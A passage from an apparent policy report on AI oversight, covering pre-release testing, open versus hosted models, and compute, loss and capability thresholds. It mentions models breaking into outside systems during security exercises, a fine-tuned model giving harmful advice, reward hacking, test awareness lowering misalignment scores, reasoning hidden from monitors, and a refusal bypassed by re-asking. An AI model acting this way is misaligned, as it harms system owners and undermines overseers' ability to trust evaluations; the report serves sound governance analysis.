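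Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, according to Nature Asia's summary of their January 2026 paper in *Nature*. The altered model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, including some harmful or violent advice, while the original model gave none. This figure is not an estimate for ordinary fine-tuning, because few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code and the questions were chosen to reveal the effect. The result still undermines the assumption that developers need to retest only the behaviour they meant to change.

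### Real users and rare events

The remaining difficulty is that the public asks questions that testers didn't choose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares estimates made before release with the rates of misbehaviour that developers later measured in real use. Its method takes the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. The study also compares this method with the more usual testing on especially difficult prompts.

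Replaying ordinary conversations estimated the rate of disallowed content more accurately than difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. Replay was more accurate in all four categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the five with smaller changes. Only three of its nine estimates were more accurate than assuming the old rate would continue. Difficult prompts can show what a model does under pressure, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the public will see that behaviour.

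Replay has limits too. The conversations contain the older model's replies, and users might have responded differently to the new model's. Replay also requires a stock of real conversations, which outside laboratories, unlike established developers, usually don't have. Finally, past conversations cannot include uses that only become possible with a new tool.

Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service agents with simulated customers before release. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper on the system, reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations finish in under ten minutes and have caught failed attempts to use tools and a faulty configuration of the software around the model. But in the simulation, tools that would alter a customer's records return made-up responses, so the bank cannot learn from it what happens when a real transaction goes wrong. The paper therefore recommends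 combining simulation with evaluation on live customers.

Rare behaviour is a problem for even the most realistic test. Suppose Juniper gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and the developer examines 10,000. The chance of finding no case at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a system handles 10 million conversations a day after release, a behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations will occur about 100 times a day. A small test can miss behaviour that is much more common than this. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's 300 runs, but if its true rate were 1 per cent, 300 independent runs would still show no attempts about one time in twenty. AISI ran 100 scenarios three times each, so the runs were not fully independent, and the result is somewhat weaker evidence than 300 independent runs would provide.

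Testers can also fail to think of a situation. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

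### The case for testing before release

Testing before release is still necessary. Monitoring and incident reports begin only once people are using the system, whereas a test can find a danger before then. If the developer is about to publish a model's weights, the test is also the last chance to withhold the model.

Tests already change what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes results that indicated a risk of help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. The company released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for earlier models. It also temporarily set its cybersecurity filters more cautiously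 than usual, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic was judging its own product, but without the tests it would have had little basis for choosing particular safeguards.

A laboratory can also run tests that nobody should run on the public. It can remove the filters, assign a hacking task and repeat the same scenario on eight models, as AISI did in October. Live monitoring rarely allows such a clean comparison because each model has different users and safeguards.

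Some of the faults described above are easier to fix than others. Testers can spend more if their budget is too small, and they can add questions from sad or mistaken users to the usual benchmarks. Evaluation awareness is harder to remove, because models may get better at recognising tests as the tests become more realistic.

### What a result permits, and when to test again

Evidence that a system can carry out an attack stays valid longer than evidence that it cannot. If Juniper completes an attack in the laboratory, that version is capable of the attack, and later tests with a larger budget will not change that finding. If it fails, the result holds only for the budget, tools and instructions that the testers used. A regulator can reasonably demand safeguards after one well-documented success, but should not remove them after one failed attempt.

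A good result can support releasing a particular version, with particular tools and filters, for uses similar to those in the test. The record should state the token budget, whether scores were still rising at that limit, the number of runs, and how often the model's output mentioned a possible test. A later reader cannot tell from a verdict of "safe" alone whether it still applies.

No study here supports treating a test result as valid for a fixed period. The result should lapse when one of the conditions it depends on changes, and the evidence suggests the following triggers.

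| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights, from an update or fine-tuning | Capabilities, refusals and accuracy, including with emotional or mistaken users |
| A new personality or standing instructions | Accuracy and agreement with false beliefs |
| New tools, permissions or internet access | Long tasks using those tools, including tasks with no permitted solution |
| A filter removed or replaced | Attempts to get round the safeguards |
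| Cheaper tokens or longer permitted runs | Dangerous capabilities, at the larger budget |
| An incident that the tests did not anticipate | The new scenario, on every model still in use |

Prices fall gradually rather than on a single day, so it is also sensible to set a deadline for retesting. Xavier's proposed cycle of three or six months would do, though the interval is a judgement rather than a finding.

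Developers adjust prompts and filters constantly, so repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. Nubank's ten-minute batches suggest that it is practical to run a short screen after each small change, while developers keep the full set for new weights, new powers and serious incidents. But the screen must test the behaviour that the change could affect, because a developer that checked only general knowledge and refusals would have passed most of the warm models.

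The second row of the table is probably the easiest to neglect. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Ibrahim and colleagues work, warns that current safety standards focus on capabilities and high-risk uses and might overlook seemingly harmless changes in personality. The company that gives Juniper a warmer manner knows about the change, but Juniper's original developer may not, so a duty to retest that binds only the developer would not cover it.

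## How oversight differs for hosted models, open weights, internal models and built-in products

The options for responding to a bad test result depend on how the model reaches people. If the hypothetical model Juniper runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can correct a fault for every user in an afternoon. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope they switch. The table compares four ways a model can reach users. A model can use several at once, as Juniper does after its first year.

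| Route | When does exposure begin? | What can anyone observe afterwards? | Can the developer or maker undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | When the developer opens the interface, sometimes to selected customers first | The developer sees requests and answers; outsiders see only the answers to their own questions | Yes, within hours, apart from answers the model has already given |
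| Open weights | When the files go online | Download counts, and any harm that becomes public | No |
| Internal model | When staff first give it real work, possibly months before release | The developer's logs, which outsiders see only by law or agreement | Only in part: staff can stop using it, but its code and its influence on later models remain |
| Built-in product | When the product reaches its first users | Fault reports, and any data the product sends back | Only in part: an update or recall works if the maker can reach every unit |

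### Hosted models

Hosting leaves the developer with the most options. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who has access, and withdraw the model. For example, Anthropic announced on 8 December 2026 that Claude would stop helping anyone with research into defeating encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking*). A developer can impose such a rule on every user of a hosted model at once, but not on downloaded copies.

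Governments can use the same controls. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model. Anthropic could comply because the model ran on servers it controlled.

Withdrawing a model has limits even when the developer hosts it. If Juniper has already written a working attack for a customer, the customer still has it after the developer switches Juniper off. Withdrawal may also harm businesses that depend on the model. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses these controls over the stolen copy. The section on monitoring covers how well developers use the access that hosting gives them.

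### Open weights

Publishing the weights permanently gives up all these options. A developer can still train the model beforehand to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often reverse such training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking again. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Developers therefore have to put any reliable safeguards in place before publication, when they decide what to leave out of training, what to test and whether to publish at all.

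Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it to stay the same. It may also pay much less. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices benefit criminals as much as hospitals testing their own networks.

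### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce the danger of an open-weight model before publishing it. It announced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on 23 October 2026. Customers could use the model that day through Moonshot's apps and interface, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

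Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

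Developers rarely publish such a direct measurement of a safeguard's effect, which in this case was fairly small. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but without the removal the model would have scored 57.2 points above K3, and the removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Exploiting a flaw probably draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also try to train the missing material back in.

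Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the absolute frontier of hacking ability with open weights, but it did not claim that K3.1 Pro was harmless. It ranked the model below closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. If so, withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little on this kind of task. But every developer can use the same reasoning, and although each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, the models anyone can download keep getting more capable.

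Independent tests later supported part of Moonshot's case. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes attacks on three simulated company networks. On the easiest, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Martin. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 only came close. With so few attempts, these small differences mean little. Neither model completed the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so, so Kimi was clearly not ahead of every closed model.

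It was, however, the first open-weight model AISI had found at this level, so it did extend what downloadable models could do in long attacks. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-guarded company might fare better.

AISI published these results 34 days after the weights came out, too late to affect Moonshot's decision to release them. The assessment of K3 was better timed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, appeared on 23 July, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights at the end of the month. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A more alarming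 result could still have led Moonshot to delay the release.

K3.1 Pro's twelve days of hosted access offered a similar but short opportunity. Regulators could make such a period compulsory and end it only when an independent tester has reported. That would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, so it makes most sense for models that might be more capable than those already openly available.

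### How much time defenders have

Open-weight models match the abilities of the best closed models after a lag, whose length depends on what researchers measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured overall capability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between them. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

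Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking ability. In July, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated 6 to 7 months in October, before K3.1 Pro's release. After testing K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The best current estimates are therefore about 3 months for overall capability and 4 to 7 months for hacking.

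These figures may still make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may train on public questions, even by accident.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. A bank with access to a strong closed model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get a similar model without filters. It can also replace equipment that no longer receives security fixes. Several months may be enough to repair a program, but a hospital or water company might need longer just to buy new equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. Regulators get the same advance notice, since testing a closed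 model in June gives them a rough idea of what anyone may be able to download by winter.

This lead doesn't help against every attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that GLM 5.3's Firefox attacks, mentioned earlier, exploited flaws for which developers had published fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The model worked from those fixes. A lead of several months helps against such attacks only if defenders use it to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

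A model's size also gives defenders some protection. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people will have to rent specialised chips to run it, and the rental company can at least check who its customers are. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

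### Internal models

An internal model can affect the outside world before it is released, or even if it never is. Suppose a developer's engineers start using a model called Juniper in March, and the developer releases it in September. In those six months, Juniper writes part of the software that will filter users' requests and grades training examples for its successor. If a serious fault emerges in July, the developer can stop using Juniper that day. But it must also find the code and examples that Juniper worked on, and a successor that has already been trained on those examples may keep what it learned from them.

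A model can also affect other organisations directly, as when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the security exercises described earlier. The owner of an affected system may not know that an AI model was involved.

Published comparisons do not show what developers' internal models can do. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An authority that follows only public releases will underestimate what the best models can do and how long their developers have relied on them. Duties covering internal models therefore have to begin before a product reaches the market, for example with a large training run or the first use by staff.

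### Products with AI built in

A hospital may use a scanner for ten years, long after the AI company has stopped working on the model inside it. The scanner's maker needs to update the software during that time, but if the regulator must approve every significant change separately, useful improvements may arrive late or not at all.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. It first issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan sets out the maker's intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan along with the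 device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new application for each (legal briefing on Mondaq). The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

A hypothetical program marks possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it every year on images from newer scanners. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and to raise no more false alarms than the old one. If a version fails, the maker keeps the old one in use. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumours as well.

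This works because the program has one job, a clear measure of success, and changes whose effects the maker can largely foresee. A general-purpose model has none of these. The European Commission considers it infeasible to list such a model's tasks precisely, so nobody can write an acceptance test for each one. It is also hard to keep a change to one behaviour from affecting others. When Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer, the models became less accurate, and a plan for changes of tone might not have included a test of accuracy. A single plan for the whole of Juniper would probably be either too vague to limit anything or too narrow to cover most updates.

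The approach suits a narrow product built on Juniper much better. A company whose device summarises clinical notes can define what a good summary must contain and test every new version of Juniper against that definition. The company also has to control when Juniper changes, because the developer of a hosted model may alter or retire it at any time. It therefore needs either a contract for a fixed version or a downloaded copy of the weights, so the permanence of open weights is an advantage for this kind of buyer.

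Regulators could also borrow the idea for routine changes to the general-purpose model itself. For example, they might approve filter updates in advance, provided each new filter blocks at least as many dangerous requests as the old one in an agreed test. New weights or tools would still need a fresh review.

### The same model in different countries

Exposure can also begin at different times in different places. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States to find how often releases were delayed or withheld, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

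Companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 and 15 per cent. The best models, those that reached the top of Epoch's index, always arrived in the UK on time. Only one was late to the EU, where the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived after 71 days, though developers there could use the model through its API from the start. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market.

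GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or missing language support. The total appears to count EU and UK cases separately. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's general-purpose duties applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

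The number of delays is more certain than their causes. Public sources do not always reveal why a company waited, and a company with an unfinished product may find it convenient to blame a regulator. Comparing the EU with the UK provides better evidence about the causes. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. European regulators might therefore prevent some delays by explaining the existing rules sooner, without weakening them.

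Delaying a release in one region does little to control open weights, because people in Paris can download a file on the day a company in California or Beijing publishes it. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 series excluded people and companies based in the EU. That probably deterred businesses that take legal advice, but it could not stop people who were willing to ignore the licence.

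Delays can also leave defenders with less time. If a European bank gets a closed model 71 days late, it loses between a third and three-fifths of a four-to-seven-month lead. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than regulation does. Under the US export controls of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both Mythos and the widely available Fable. Defenders abroad temporarily had access to neither model, though anyone could still download the latest open-weight models.

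## Which measurements decide when oversight applies

A duty that begins while a model is still inside the company needs a trigger that someone can measure there. Lawmakers and developers have used or proposed training compute, pretraining loss and measured capability as triggers. A rule sets a threshold, a value above which a duty, a test or a limit applies. The table lists two kinds of capability measurement, because a general score and a test for one dangerous skill have different weaknesses.

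| Measure | Who produces the figure | When it becomes available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, from its plans and logs | Roughly before training starts, exactly when it ends | The same capability needs less compute each year |
| Pretraining loss | The developer, using text kept out of training | During pretraining, before the model can work as an assistant | Later training can add a lot of capability without changing it |
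| Combined capability index | The developer or an outside organisation, from many benchmarks | After training, once the model has taken enough tests | One number hides particular strengths, and two indexes can disagree |
| Dangerous-capability test | The developer, a government institute or a hired evaluator | After training, and again after important changes | A model may fail only because the testers gave it too little time or too few tools |

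### Training compute

Existing laws rely mainly on compute. The rule of thumb mentioned earlier is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from the way a network learns. For each token, the software does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is

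6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the model's provider stricter duties. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. The example is therefore more than twice the European threshold and less than a quarter of the Californian one. The hypothetical model Juniper, at 6 × 10^25, also falls between the two.

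Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it indicates a model's loss, capabilities and risks, and that regulators need not measure it again after every fine-tuning. Developers also have to reserve chips before a large run, so they can calculate the total months ahead. (How an outsider could confirm that total is a matter for the section on verifying chips and training.)

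The total leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. In AISI's tests, the same models completed far longer hacking tasks when they could use 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

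A fixed number also becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens. They first compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Meta had used the same methods and data at different sizes within each family, so the researchers could estimate the effect of extra compute. Capability rose by about 0.168 units on their scale for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. They then found that the best models were gaining about 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained. Without better methods, a developer would have needed about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168), to get that gain.

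At that rate, a developer could match the 2.4 × 10^25 model a year later with 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line. A capability that once needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because extra compute seemed to help the newest family much less. At fiftyfold a year, the 15 months would shrink to 7. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and can reach a given capability with even less training compute of their own.

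A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that the problem already affects frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had assumed much more, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that many of the models used far less, and that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 operations.

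### What that does to California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins to train such a model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to frontier models. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents involving one. Its safety framework also covers only these models. So a company can be a frontier developer because of one very large training run, while most of its products fall outside these duties. Going by Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall outside them. A less efficient rival could use 2 × 10^26 operations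 to train a weaker model and have to publish a report on it.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The Act counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as for the original training run. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the compute of a single training run, so a Claude model retrained from an earlier one might still exceed the threshold. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its models whether or not they meet the threshold. But it could stop, and state officials can't enforce the Act's requirements where the threshold isn't met.

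European law covers more because its threshold is a tenth of California's and the AI Act's recitals expressly count computing used for synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. 机器之心 reports that New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. By the calculation above, a tenfold cut would gain about 15 months.

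### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, and the pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.92, and at 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. People in this debate also call pretraining loss log-perplexity.

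In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the prediction losses of the company's models and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress on prediction should be tracked because most of what AI systems can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

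*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Another limit and another milestone would follow. The section on slowing development covers what it would take to halt development at such a limit.

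Loss has an advantage over capability tests because it indicates a stronger model before anyone has thought of the right test, and before the developer starts the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to act.

#### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two connected lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

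OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. Loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or nearly a year and a half at the older one. At the newer rate, developers would have to agree on a limit almost immediately for it to matter.

There are good reasons not to extend the steep line very far. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a rapid catch-up followed by slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. The measurement could also explain part of the line's shape, because OpenAI changed how it splits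 text into tokens during the period and the sample of code is small.

Combined capability indexes show no matching break. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Presumably a model could predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from reasoning at length, and so score only a little higher. Until someone explains the mismatch between loss and capability, a regulator can't use a fall in loss to predict how much capability will rise.

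#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed sharing such data, but opposed using loss alone as a limit. The clearest objection is based on four OpenAI models. Faisal reports the scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
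| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, reinforcement learning and reasoning raised the score by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since developers would move staff and chips to kinds of training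 it didn't restrict.

Kaplan also worries about that shift, because developers might apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, 机器之心 reports Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through later training together. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is weak because the four models come from one company and their scores differ only modestly. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could lower its score without making it any safer. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors would miss it. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

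Developers could also make a model's loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about a company that had changed its training objective for reasons of its own. Kaplan argues that a poor loss doesn't hurt a company commercially because customers don't choose a model by its loss, whereas to lower a capability score the company must either sell a worse product or lie. This overstates the difference, because a developer that stops every test at a small token budget will also get a low capability score without harming the product.

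#### Comparing one company with another

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. These are far below any loss OpenAI has reported, but they do not show that Claude 1 is a better predictor than GPT-6.2 Astra.

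The way a company splits text into tokens can greatly change a model's loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's software splits the page into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would put it closer to any fixed limit on loss per token even if its models were no better at prediction.

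This is one of the easier problems to solve. An independent body could choose a collection of text and divide each model's total loss on it by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. The body would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, since a developer could otherwise train on it or deliberately avoid similar text.

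Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, arguing that a flawed first standard can be improved. The case for such a limit is stronger for deciding when oversight applies than for deciding when development must stop. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, so it can justify starting tests early. But o3 shows that a high loss is not a good reason to exempt a model from oversight.

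### Measured capability

Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but it takes more work to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent. If C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model two units above scores 88. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, provided enough other models link their tests together.

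The drawback of an overall score is that it reduces everything a model can do to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If an agency worried about hacking bases its threshold on the overall score, a model that is especially good at coding might therefore cross it too late.

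A law would also have to name a particular index. OpenAI's o3 scores about 147 on Epoch AI's public index and 149 on Anthropic's internal one, so a threshold of 148 would cover the model only on the internal index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic's comparison with rivals is also uneven, because it tests Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, according to 机器之心. Even a single index has a margin of error, and the 90 per cent range for o3's public score runs from about 145 to 148.5.

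Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can cause a specific harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold based on such a test is easy to justify to the public and shows a developer which safeguards to add, but whether a model crosses it depends on the details of the test. For example, a rule might apply if a model completes a simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would trigger the rule by chance in 37 per cent of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would fail to trigger it in 17 per cent. More attempts would reduce these errors but would not make up for a token budget that was too small, so the rule has to specify the budget and the tools as well as the score.

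To notice AI speeding up its own development, it matters most to measure models' skill at AI research, which Kinniment and colleagues find increasingly hard to do.

Capability scores are also published late, and those for internal models may never be published. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models, which scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November score was nearly seven points above that of Fable 5.2, the best model available to Anthropic's customers. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Applying a capability threshold to internal use requires someone with access to test the model inside the developer, as discussed in the section on oversight inside the developer.

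### Combining the measures

Adding a second measure helps only if the rule also states how to combine the two. Suppose a regulator had applied a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability threshold of 140 to the four OpenAI models above. A rule that required crossing either one would have covered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, while a rule that required crossing both would have covered none of them. It makes sense to let any one measure suffice for light duties, such as notifying an authority or allowing a test, but a rule that blocks a release or stops training needs stronger evidence.

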